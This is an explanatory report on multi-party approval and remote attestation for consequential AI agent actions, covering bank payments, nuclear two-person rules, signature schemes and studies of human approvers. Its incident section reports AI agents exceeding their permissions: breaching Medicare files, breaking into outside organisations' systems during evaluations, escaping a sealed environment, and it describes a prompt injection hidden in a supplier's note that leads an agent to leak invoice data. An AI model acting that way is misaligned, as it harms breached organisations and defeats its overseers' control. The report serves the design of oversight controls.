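# Multi-party control and attested runtimes as requirements for high-impact AI in regulated settings

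## What are multi-party control and attested runtimes?

Multi-party control and attested runtimes are security controls that some proposals would apply to an AI system's most consequential actions. Multi-party control requires at least two authorised parties to approve an action before it takes effect. An attested runtime is an environment in which an AI system runs and whose software and settings a remote party has checked using cryptographic evidence. Armed forces and banks have long used multi-party control. Attestation comes from computer security, where its uses include network equipment and the devices people use to log in to websites.

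For example, a bank might use an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can operate other software, to prepare a transfer of 5 million euros to a supplier. The agent fills in the amount, account number and reason, and passes the order to the bank's payment system, but it cannot send the money itself. Two employees must each read and approve the order. The bank also checks what software the agent is running. The agent's computer sends a signed record of the agent's program and settings, and the bank compares this with the record for the version that its security staff approved. If an approval is missing or the records differ, the bank does not send the money. A transfer of this size is a high-impact action, meaning an action that is hard to reverse or can seriously harm people, money or infrastructure.

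### Two people for one action

Multi-party control with exactly two parties is called dual control or dual authorisation. Larger groups can use k-of-n approval, in which any k of n named approvers are enough. If any two of three can approve, for example, one absence does not block approval.

Dual authorization, as defined in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires at least two authorised persons, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. A second employee who approves payment orders he cannot interpret does not meet this definition.

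A closely related control is separation of duties, which divides a task so that the person who prepares it cannot also approve it. In the example from NIST's *SoD* entry, whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce this in advance by declaring two roles incompatible, so that no one ever holds both. It can instead enforce it at the moment of use, by letting any authorised user take the first step and any other authorised user take the second. NIST gives the two-person rule as an example of this second method. Under control AC-5 in NIST's *SP 800-53*, the aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", that is, by an employee acting without an accomplice.

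The best-known two-person rule guards nuclear weapons. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at Delta One, a former control centre for Minuteman missiles. The two officers on duty would have received a coded order, verified it, unlocked a safe and taken out one launch key each. After a countdown, both had to turn their keys at the same time. The launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A launch also needed a "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post.

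Locks can also require two people. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) allows critical components to be stored in a vault or container inside an area that nobody may enter alone. Each entrance has either two padlocks, with no one person able to open both, or a lock that needs two separate combinations. The same instruction bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team, so here too the rule depends on people's qualifications as well as their number.

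The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) govern the Minuteman III missiles in service today. Both crew members must authenticate an order before they send a launch command. One may sleep on duty, but both must be awake while, for instance, the container with the authentication codes is unlocked. At least two control centres must normally be able to monitor and block each launch site. A timer of at least 30 minutes applies to a launch command with a single vote, which gives the other centres time to notice and stop it. The other centres therefore provide a further check in case someone gets past the two-person control.

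According to *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), the Air Force's aim is that nobody acting alone should be able to mishandle a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, whether by error or by doing something forbidden. This aim covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage, but not the decision to launch. According to the National Park Service, only the President could authorise a Minuteman launch, and he could do so alone. A process can therefore require two people at one step but only one at the step before, so anyone assessing such a rule for AI has to ask which step it covers.

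Banks call multi-party control maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. In *Why Dual Approval Matters*, Kayhan (2024) describes how it works for Citi's business customers. One person, the maker, creates a payment request. The system sends it to a pool of checkers the customer chose beforehand, and one of them verifies it on a separate device and releases the money. Customers decide which types and sizes of transaction need a check. Kayhan recommends at least three nominated approvers for each eligible transaction, because people fall ill and go on holiday. The control is meant to stop payment scams, theft with stolen passwords, typing errors and fraud by staff. Kayhan gives no figures on how often a checker catches any of these, and is writing for a bank that offers the feature.

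Vendors build the rule into banking software. Oracle's *Maker – Checker* describes a payments product in which another user with the right permissions must authorise every operation. Supervisors have also asked for the broader principle. *Segregation of Functions*, in a 2019 version of the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), advised that no single person should have unrestricted authority to start a transaction, bind the bank's branch, make the payment and also account for it.

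The launch officers perform the same act at the same time, whereas the bank's maker and checker perform different acts in sequence, and the maker counts as one of the two people. These differences matter for AI because if a bank replaces the maker with an AI agent and changes nothing else, only one human is left. NIST's definition requires two persons, so the agent would not count towards it. The 5-million-euro payment above therefore has two human approvers in addition to the agent that prepared it.

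The other difference is what enforces the rule. At Delta One, the 12 feet between the keys partly enforced it. In a bank, a program records who approved what and releases the payment when the record is complete. Someone who can alter the program can get round the rule. An AI agent increases this dependence on software, since its own software may also write the payment description that the approvers read.

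### Checking what software is running

Remote attestation is a procedure for checking what a computer is running without relying on the program to identify itself, because a tampered program can report that it is the genuine one. The computer sends signed measurements to a distant party, which checks them before trusting the computer.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the software and settings loaded into an environment. If someone changes a single line of the program, the hash changes, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct a different program with the same hash. The hash that an approved version should produce is called its reference value. Comparing the measurement with the reference value replaces inspecting millions of lines of code.

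The measurement is useful only if the program being measured cannot forge it, so it comes from a more protected part of the machine. Often that part belongs to a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is either part of a processor or a virtual machine protected by the processor, and it is isolated from the rest of the computer and from the computer's operator. (A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, and one physical machine can run many of them.) If the bank rents computing power from a cloud company, the TEE is supposed to keep out that company's administrators as well as outside intruders.

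The usual vocabulary for all this comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's technical standards. The document has the approval of the IETF community but is informational, so it is not itself a standard that anyone must follow. It separates three roles:

- The attester is the computer that produces evidence about itself. In the bank example, this is the machine on which the agent runs.
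- The verifier is the party that checks this evidence against the values it expects. The bank's security department could run it, or an outside firm.
- The relying party is the party that acts on the verifier's result. Here it is the payment system, which accepts or refuses the order.

Birkholz and colleagues compare one common arrangement to a passport. A citizen (the attester) sends documents to the passport agency (the verifier), receives a passport (the result) and shows it at an immigration desk (the relying party). The immigration officer does not re-examine those documents, but he applies his own rules and may turn away a traveller with a valid passport. Similarly, the payment system can have its own policy, such as allowing a machine with a positive result to send small payments but not large ones. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when a bank runs its own verifier.

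The verifier establishes only that the machine matches a policy somebody wrote. Birkholz and colleagues describe attested systems as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'". If the bank's staff approved a version with a serious flaw, every machine running that version will pass. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice. Attestation provides evidence about trustworthiness, and the relying party decides whether to trust the system. If a machine fails, its owner can reduce its access or flag it for repair instead of cutting it off entirely.

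One use they list is a bank system that refuses to transact with another system not known to be in a good state, which is close to the case of the payment agent. Others have since applied the idea explicitly to AI. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a research proposal on managing the identities of AI systems, recommends that organisations aim to run their highest-risk agents in TEEs. These are agents with access to sensitive data, agents that operate across organisational boundaries, and agents whose model's origin cannot be verified by software alone.

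### What each control tells the bank

The bank uses the approvals to check whether the right people agreed to this action and the attestation to check whether the expected software is running, and either check can pass when the other fails.

Suppose an intruder has altered the agent's program, so that the approval screen shows the supplier's account number while the order itself carries a different one. Two managers, both entitled to approve and both paying attention, read the screen and agree. The two-person rule has been satisfied in full, and 5 million euros are about to go to a thief. Attestation can stop this. The altered program produces a different measurement, the verifier finds that it does not match the reference value, and the payment system holds the order. (The hash does have to cover the part of the program that the intruder changed.)

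Suppose instead that the software is unchanged, but a thief has stolen an employee's username and password. He logs in and instructs the agent to pay an account he controls. A program's hash does not depend on who gives it instructions, so the measurement still matches and the attestation is valid, but it does not stop the payment. Kayhan recommends dual approval for several threats, including stolen credentials. Under dual approval, the payment also needs the consent of a second person, whose login the thief does not have.

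Writers on security also treat the two needs separately. Birkholz and colleagues want assurance that "only authorized code and users" can control critical processes in power grids and chemical plants, which is one requirement on software and another on people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, likewise lists attestation and authorisation as separate practices. It defines authorisation as ensuring that some person or organisation has sanctioned the agent to act and that the agent's permissions have the right scope, which is broader than approving a single payment.

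The payment can also be a mistake even when both controls work. The approved agent, running on a genuine machine, might misread an invoice, and both approvers might miss the error. There is less room for this with conventional software. *Who Governs the Machine?* argues that attesting the platform effectively attests the behaviour when code is fixed and always follows the same path, but that AI agents do not meet this condition. The measurement identifies which agent is running but does not guarantee what it will do with a particular invoice.

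### Two meanings of "attestation"

NIST's glossary entry for "attestation" gives two different senses. In the technical sense, it is a digital signature over measurements held in hardware, which the requester then validates. Auditors and managers use the word for a statement, based on a decision, that someone has shown that specified requirements are met.

An accountant's report belongs to the latter kind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard *Attest Engagements* covers reports by a certified public accountant on a matter for which another party is responsible, such as a company's financial figures, internal controls or compliance with a law. The accountant must gather evidence, judge it against suitable criteria and remain independent. An auditor could in this sense attest that a bank's two-person rule worked properly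 over the past year, which no hardware measurement would show.

Managers also sign attestations about their own companies, with no independent accountant involved. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created a form for federal software suppliers to declare that they follow secure development practices. Earlier drafts required a top executive's signature, but the final version let a designee sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office rescinded the memoranda that required agencies to collect the form, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

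A signed form of this sort covers how a company writes its software, and its value depends on the signatory's honesty and diligence. Remote attestation covers what one machine has loaded, and its value depends on the hardware, the signing keys and the reference values. Even with a sound declaration from an agent's supplier, a bank might not know which version of the agent is running. A matching measurement would confirm the version but not show whether the supplier tested it before release.

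Some writing on AI agents uses "attestation" more broadly. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, it means any verifiable claim about an agent, a tool or a piece of content that a counterparty can use without taking the issuer's word for it. The claim could be about an agent's model version, its permissions or the authorship of a document. If a contract requires "attestation" of an AI agent, a supplier might therefore offer a signed letter, unless the contract specifies signed measurements and names the party that will check them.

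## Why are these controls proposed for the most consequential AI actions?

When an AI system only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it and can ignore it if they notice that it is wrong. An agent can act on its own. *Response to Consultation*, submitted by the Dubai company Certavixx Technologies to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter for finance, describes a financial institution that uses the same model in three ways. The model drafts research summaries for staff, recommends credit decisions to a human underwriter, and executes payments. An error in a summary wastes staff time, but an error in a payment can lose the money.

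The argument for the two controls runs as follows:

1. AI systems now carry out actions as well as advising on them.
2. Some of these actions are impossible to undo.
3. If one party can cause such an action alone, then one stolen password, one mistaken employee or one misbehaving model is enough to cause serious harm.
4. No single party should therefore be able to cause it.
5. The parties who share the decision can judge it only if they know what system they are authorising.

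Whether an action can be undone determines when a check is useful. A bank can review a payment the next morning if it can still recall the money, but if the recipient has already moved the money on, only a check before the payment would have helped. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) uses this distinction in a method for deciding where to place controls on AI agents. Under this method, organisations should check an action before it happens when a mistake would be hard to undo, and can rely on later audits when staff could still correct it.

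Single failures have come from both compromised credentials and staff mistakes. In October 2022 the Australian grocer Woolworths reported that someone had used a compromised credential to enter the systems of its online shop MyDeal. The intrusion exposed the contact details of about 2.2 million customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Claude developer Anthropic, describes reviewers who dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

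*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares misbehaving models to disloyal or careless staff. Insider risk is the danger that someone will use authorised access to do harm, intentionally or not. A misaligned model, whose goals and behaviour deviate from what its developers or users intended, can pose the same danger inside a government agency, and the paper finds that agencies have not yet adapted their insider-risk policies. Organisations already use dual control against insiders, so it makes sense for AI too if the comparison holds. But the comparison has limits. CNA reported that in October 2026 the FSB removed from its guidance a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Colleagues can usually guess what a dishonest clerk wants, such as money, but an agent may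 do harm while pursuing a goal that nobody would think dangerous.

Even if one failure is enough to cause harm, requiring several parties also has to be justified against other measures that reduce the same harm. A bank could cap an agent's transfers at 1,000 euros, or hold every payment for a day. Koch doubts that checks at the moment of action can usually make an agent with broad access safe, and wants organisations to restrict its tools and permissions first. Multi-party control is then for the remaining irreversible actions that the agent must start to do its job, where a cap or a delay would defeat the purpose.

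Attestation is needed at the last step because the managers who approve a transfer see only what the software shows them. If the machine is running a different version of the agent from the one the bank's security staff tested, the managers have approved something that nobody has examined.

### Shared control of training runs

An early proposal applied shared control to training AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments and companies could govern AI through the hardware it needs. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, and chips are easier to find and withhold than data or code. One idea in the paper is to divide control over the "start switch" of the riskiest training runs. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body would hold digital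 votes or vetoes, and the chips would begin processing only after every party had cryptographically signed the job.

The same paper describes chips that could prove remotely to a regulator that they are operating legitimately, and would stop working if they were not. It presents this as a separate mechanism but suggests that engineers could build the shared start switch in a similar way. With both, a regulator could vote on whether a job starts and get evidence about the machines running it.

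As a precedent, Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, which are locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable without a code. They say these locks require several authorised people to unlock a weapon, which reduces the risk of error or malice and increases accountability. The idea of building the rule into the device carries over to AI. A company that defied its regulator would still lack the signatures its chips need, just as a thief who steals a locked weapon lacks the code. The comparison is weaker on the burden to owners, because a nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life without anyone losing by it, while a locked chip can't do the continuous work it was bought for.

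Sastry and colleagues call multi-party control speculative and think that only extreme scenarios may justify it. They warn that it could put "enormous power in the hands of every party" that holds a veto, although it could also spread power more widely by preventing any lone actor from starting a dangerous run. They note that well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects before, including some that would have served the vetoes' own aims. The severity of this risk depends on the voting rule, since a requirement that every party sign lets any one of them block a run, while a two-of-three rule lets two parties proceed over the third's objection.

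Voters also need to know enough about a run to judge it, but some of that information is trade secrets or personal data. Sastry and colleagues suggest more research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it.

A training run differs from a deployed action in ways that affect both controls. A developer plans a large run well ahead and spends heavily on it, so a two-week wait for a vote may be tolerable. But the voters have to forecast what the finished model will be able to do and who will use it. A transfer of 5 million euros is easier to judge, because the amount and the payee are on the order. Deployed actions are difficult to control because there can be so many of them, since many copies of a model can run at once and each can produce orders that need a decision.

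Sastry and colleagues would extend extra scrutiny to the riskiest "inference jobs", meaning uses of a trained model, as well as to training. But a chip has no practical way to tell a request for a 5-million-euro transfer from a request for a meeting summary, since both are small amounts of similar computation. The control over a payment therefore belongs in an execution gate rather than in the chip. An execution gate is a component outside the AI system that holds the power to carry out an action and does so only when set conditions are met. For a bank, this is the payment system.

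### Would the controls have stopped the incidents of 2026?

AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, which allows a rough test of the argument. The facts below come from the companies, governments and news outlets concerned. The judgements about what approval or attestation would have changed are this report's own.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, and emailed the Australian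 authorities on 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything. In a statement carried by Cyprus Mail, the company said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

The Prime Minister later described the hack as minor, and it broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government still accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one for a new AI safety regulator.

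An approval rule would probably not have stopped this agent. Its job was to read about public spending, and requiring two signatures for every web page would have made that research impractical. An execution gate would have had to recognise one particular request as an attempt to reach non-public files and hold it for approval. Software cannot yet do this reliably. Koch cites WebGuard, a benchmark on which leading models without special safeguards caught fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites, although newer models may do better. It would have been easier to intervene after the agent's failed attempt at the first agency. A rule that suspended the agent at that point, until two people had reviewed what it was doing, might have ended the run before it reached Medicare.

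Attestation alone would have changed nothing, because OpenAI itself was running this internal version and the agent's measurement would presumably have matched the expected one. Attestation could have helped as part of a stricter policy, for example if OpenAI's network had refused internet access to any version without the public safeguards.

The incidents at Anthropic are a better argument for attestation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs of tests that measure how well the company's models can attack computer systems. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or while interacting with it, and broke into three organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding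 between the two companies had left the access open, and neither company noticed. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in evaluations that the same partner had built.

Requiring two people to approve the start of each test would not have helped, because both would have believed that the environment was sealed. Requiring approval for each outgoing connection would also have failed, because nobody sets up an approval step for connections they think are impossible.

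A configuration check probably would have stopped the tests before they began, but only if it covered the network settings, including those on equipment outside the test machine, and somebody had recorded "no internet access" as the expected setting. That record could have been wrong too, because the fault began as a misunderstanding. If the partner had taken the reference value from its own faulty set-up, the faulty machine would have matched it.

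Anthropic similarly lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and it now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. An engineer can do this check without cryptography by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Remote attestation would help when the developer cannot inspect the partner's machines and would otherwise have to take the partner's word.

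Even a perfect configuration check would have missed two other cases that Anthropic mentions. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given it internet access. In the other, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July after escaping from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. In both cases, the software and settings could have been exactly what the operators expected.

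### Which actions should qualify?

In these incidents the harm arose during research or testing, and a list of dangerous jobs might not have included the Medicare research at all. An organisation therefore has to classify individual actions. Laws define high-impact AI in their own ways, but for an organisation's internal rules five features of an action are useful:

- Reversibility is whether someone can reliably stop the action, correct it or compensate for it.
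- Value is how much money or property a mistake could cost.
- The number of people affected matters, along with how badly the action could hurt them.
- Speed of spread is how far an error can travel before a person notices it. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, harmful software that the model had published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- Delegated authority is what the agent may do without asking, and which other systems it can reach.

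Certavixx Technologies uses a similar list to sort AI systems into four tiers. The lowest contains assistants that only draft or analyse. The second contains systems that recommend decisions to people, and the third contains systems that take reversible actions within set limits. The top tier covers consequential or hard-to-reverse actions, such as payments, market trades and customer messages with legal effect. The company lists dual control as part of the minimum only for this tier. It describes the tiers as illustrative and has not tested them on any data, but sorting by authority has the practical advantage that a supplier cannot avoid the controls by calling its agent a "copilot" or a "workflow tool".

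In Koch's worked example of such a rule, a company uses an agent to search approved suppliers' catalogues, compare quotes and draft purchase orders, but requires human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros. The figure is illustrative and does not come from any standard. The rule is easy to enforce because the amount is on the order, so a program can check it before the order leaves the company. Koch leaves the requirement that supplier rankings be fair to design, audits and human review rather than to a program, because it calls for human judgement.

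Koch recommends writing each rule as seven items: who acts, the type of action, the resource it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence and the owner of the rule. For the 5,000-euro rule, the agent is the actor, the action is creating a purchase order and the resource is the company's money. The condition is that the amount exceeds 5,000 euros, and the decision is to pass the order to a person. The evidence is an approval token with the requester's identity and the time, kept in a log that nobody can alter, and the procurement department could own the rule. This rule requires only one human approver. For multi-party control, the company would need to require a second, perhaps only above a higher amount such as 50,000 euros.

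The amount spent is, on its own, a poor guide to an action's impact. An agent could place ten orders of 4,900 euros with the same supplier and spend 49,000 euros without approval. Koch warns that an agent may look harmless at each step while the whole sequence is unacceptable, so the threshold should apply to the total per supplier over, say, a month. Changing a supplier's bank account number costs nothing, yet it redirects every later payment. Adding a company to the list of approved suppliers is also free, and it weakens the protection the list gives. But an order for 6,000 euros' worth of office chairs needs approval even if the shop would take them back within 30 days.

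It is safer to require these controls for any action with one sufficiently bad feature, and for any action that changes the controls themselves. Averaging an action's scores across features would be a mistake. For example, a change of bank details scores low on value and on the number of people affected, so the average would hide the fact that it can misdirect a year of payments. Certavixx Technologies makes a similar point about whole systems, arguing that good practice elsewhere cannot offset unrestricted access to customers' funds.

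Requiring approval for too many actions overwhelms approvers. Suppose the agent drafts 200 orders a day and 10 exceed 5,000 euros. An approver can read ten orders carefully. If the company lowers the threshold to 500 euros and 120 orders qualify, an approver who spends five minutes on each needs ten hours a day. Certavixx Technologies expects human oversight to become routine approval as people grow to trust the machine, and Koch expects staff to bypass controls that make a system unusable. According to CNA, the FSB asks firms in its final guidance to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

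Some actions happen too fast for anyone to approve them first. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A purchase order can wait ten minutes for approval, but an agent blocking bank cards during a fraud cannot. The bank could instead set an automatic limit on how many cards the agent may block per minute, and require two people to approve any increase.

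## How does multi-party approval work, and how much does a second approver add?

Two signatures protect a payment only if both people signed the same order and the bank pays exactly that order. An AI agent can rewrite an order in a fraction of a second, so each approval has to belong to one fixed version. For the transfer of 5 million euros to a supplier, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The payment system freezes the order. It writes the payee, account number, amount and purpose in a fixed format, attaches the invoice, and adds a deadline and a serial number that it never uses again.
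2. The system calculates a hash of this whole package.
3. Each approver reads the package on a separate device, which recalculates the hash from the data it displays.
4. An approver who agrees signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one.
5. Before paying, the execution gate recalculates the hash of the order it is about to carry out. It counts the valid signatures from different people and checks that the deadline has not passed and that the serial number is new.

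If the agent changes one digit of the account number after the first manager signs, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Both managers then have to approve the new version. The separate devices guard against an altered agent that displays one account number and sends another.

Several proposals from 2026 contain parts of this design. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that delegate work to one another, requires a single-use token tied to the exact action, its parameters and the session. It also blocks the action if the evidence log is unreachable. But it requires a token only when a weighted sum of irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity passes a threshold, which has the same weakness as averaging an action's scores.

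*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) has each approver sign the evidence together with the decision, and counts each person once however often they sign. It acknowledges that a signature will still verify if an authorised person signs a malicious decision.

Signing the evidence that approvers review helps investigators later. According to *Guarded Commits* (2026), a log may record the outcome of an approval without that evidence. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, ties an approval to the exact state of a code change but not to a frozen copy of the evidence the approver saw. If two managers approve a fraudulent payment, a signed copy of the invoice they were shown can show whether someone deceived them or they failed to read it.

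Approvals need a deadline because circumstances change, for example when a supplier goes bankrupt between the signature and the payment. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for robots controlled by language models, would let a supervisor approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission. A high-risk approval would cover only one robot, one version of the mission and a set scope, and would expire. The organisation chooses in advance whether the system cancels or holds an action if nobody answers the approval request in time, as in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026). For a payment, cancelling or holding is usually safer than going ahead.

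### Counting signatures and splitting keys

The simplest form of k-of-n approval uses ordinary signatures. For two-of-three approval, the gate stores three public keys and requires valid signatures that match two of them. The alternative is a threshold signature, a single signature that can be made only when k key holders take part. The gate then checks one signature against one public key, however many people are involved.

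A program can split a secret key using a straight line. If the key is 7, the program might draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give three managers one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two managers can use their points to find the line and its height at x = 0, which is the key. Lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0, so one manager learns nothing about the key. To require k managers instead of two, the program uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Real schemes use enormous numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the managers calculate the signature from their points without assembling the key.

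*HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which humans authorised an AI agent, currently requires people to sign one after another. Its planned next version would use threshold signatures so that they would not have to wait for each other.

*AuthGuard-R* compares the overhead of ordinary and threshold signatures. Checking two ordinary signatures takes about twice as long as checking one. A threshold signature is compact but needs a more complicated signing procedure. Neither overhead matters much for a handful of approvers, because the main delay may be waiting for people to respond. Ordinary signatures also make it easier to hold people accountable, because with many threshold schemes the finished signature does not reveal which holders took part, and a bank would have to record their names separately.

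A k-of-n rule checks only how many keys have signed, so the organisation has to ensure that each key belongs to a different person. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives a sample two-of-three set-up for an AI agent that trades digital assets, with a limit of 10,000 dollars per transaction. The signers are a hardware wallet (a device that stores keys), a share of a split key and a "human backup". If the company's servers control the first two, the agent's trades can go through without anyone approving them.

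### The arithmetic of a second approver

Suppose each approver misses 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, meaning one person's miss doesn't make the other's more likely, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of bad requests. Out of 1,000 bad requests, 100 would get past one approver and 10 would get past two.

Real approvers share some of their mistakes, for example when a forged invoice is good enough to fool both. Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment, since one flood can disable two pumps. Their beta-factor model separates failures that hit every unit at once from those that hit each unit independently. If each approver misses 10% of bad requests and 30% of those misses are shared, both approvers miss 0.30 × 0.10 + (0.70 × 0.10)² = 3.5% of bad requests. A third required approver would lower this only to 3.03%, because the shared 3% gets past everyone.

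Approvers also refuse good requests by mistake. The table assumes that each refuses 2% of good requests, independently of the others. The 10%, 30% and 2% figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Bad requests passed, independent misses | Bad requests passed, 30% shared misses | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Both of two | 1.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.12% |

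If approvers make mistakes independently, requiring approval from two of three passes almost three times as many bad requests as requiring it from both of two, but blocks far fewer good ones. The difference in security is smaller when approvers share mistakes, because a forged invoice that fools everyone gets through under either rule.

The two-of-three figures assume that all three people vote and that one refusal does not stop a request if the other two agree. Ignoring refusals becomes dangerous in larger groups. If any two of five approvers are enough, 8.1% of bad requests pass, nearly as many as with a single approver. A dishonest employee could keep asking until two people agreed. The bank can prevent this by assigning the approvers in advance, or by holding a request for review after any refusal.

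If one approver is the thief, he will always approve his own fraud. A rule that both of two approvers must agree then passes the fraud whenever the honest approver misses it, which happens 10% of the time. Under two-of-three approval, the fraud passes if either of the two honest approvers misses it, which happens 19% of the time. A bank that worries mainly about insiders should therefore require both of two and accept more delays.

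### Evidence from cockpits and hospitals

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Skitka and colleagues (*Automation bias and errors*, 2000) asked whether crews resist it better than individuals. Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, describes the experiment, in which 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid signaled when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

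The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals on either. Neither ordering people to verify the aid's instructions nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen helped significantly. Training that explained these particular errors reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events.

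The pairs in this experiment were not approvers in the sense used here, because they shared a screen, only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The result applies best to a manager who glances at a colleague's payment screen between other tasks. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment, people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes when they worked in threes as when they worked alone.

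Hospitals provide real-world evidence on second approvers, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Of the three good-quality studies, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies examined harm to patients.

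*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) helps to explain these weak results. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose she had calculated.

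These compulsory checks were not significantly associated with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data fit both a useful reduction and a small increase. When nurses double-checked by choice, the odds of an error were 29% lower than without a double-check. This might be because voluntary checks are more careful, or because nurses choose to check when they have more time. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

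With only 36 independent checks, the study could not show whether independence helps. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed with Koyama's review that good studies are lacking, but recommended that hospitals keep using independent checks judiciously. The lesson for a bank is that a log with two names on it is poor evidence of two checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* makes the same point about hospital records, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking.

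### People approving AI agents' actions

Studies from 2026 have tested people on requests from AI agents. In most of these studies each person decided alone, so the results measure the miss rate that the calculation above set at 10%, and the measured rates are much higher.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look normal. Binding the approval to the file's hash would not help, because the approver would be signing the same file the agent sends without knowing what was in it.

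Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the screen also showed the exact details of the action, to 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a full log, and to 24.2% when it linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. The last improvement is uncertain because the interval around it includes zero. The fuller screen roughly doubled the typical decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

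These rates suggest improving the screen before adding a second person. Two independent approvers with the short description would approve 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of unsafe requests, a higher share than a single approver would with the best screen. Two independent approvers with the best screen would approve 5.9%, or 10% if they shared 30% of their misses.

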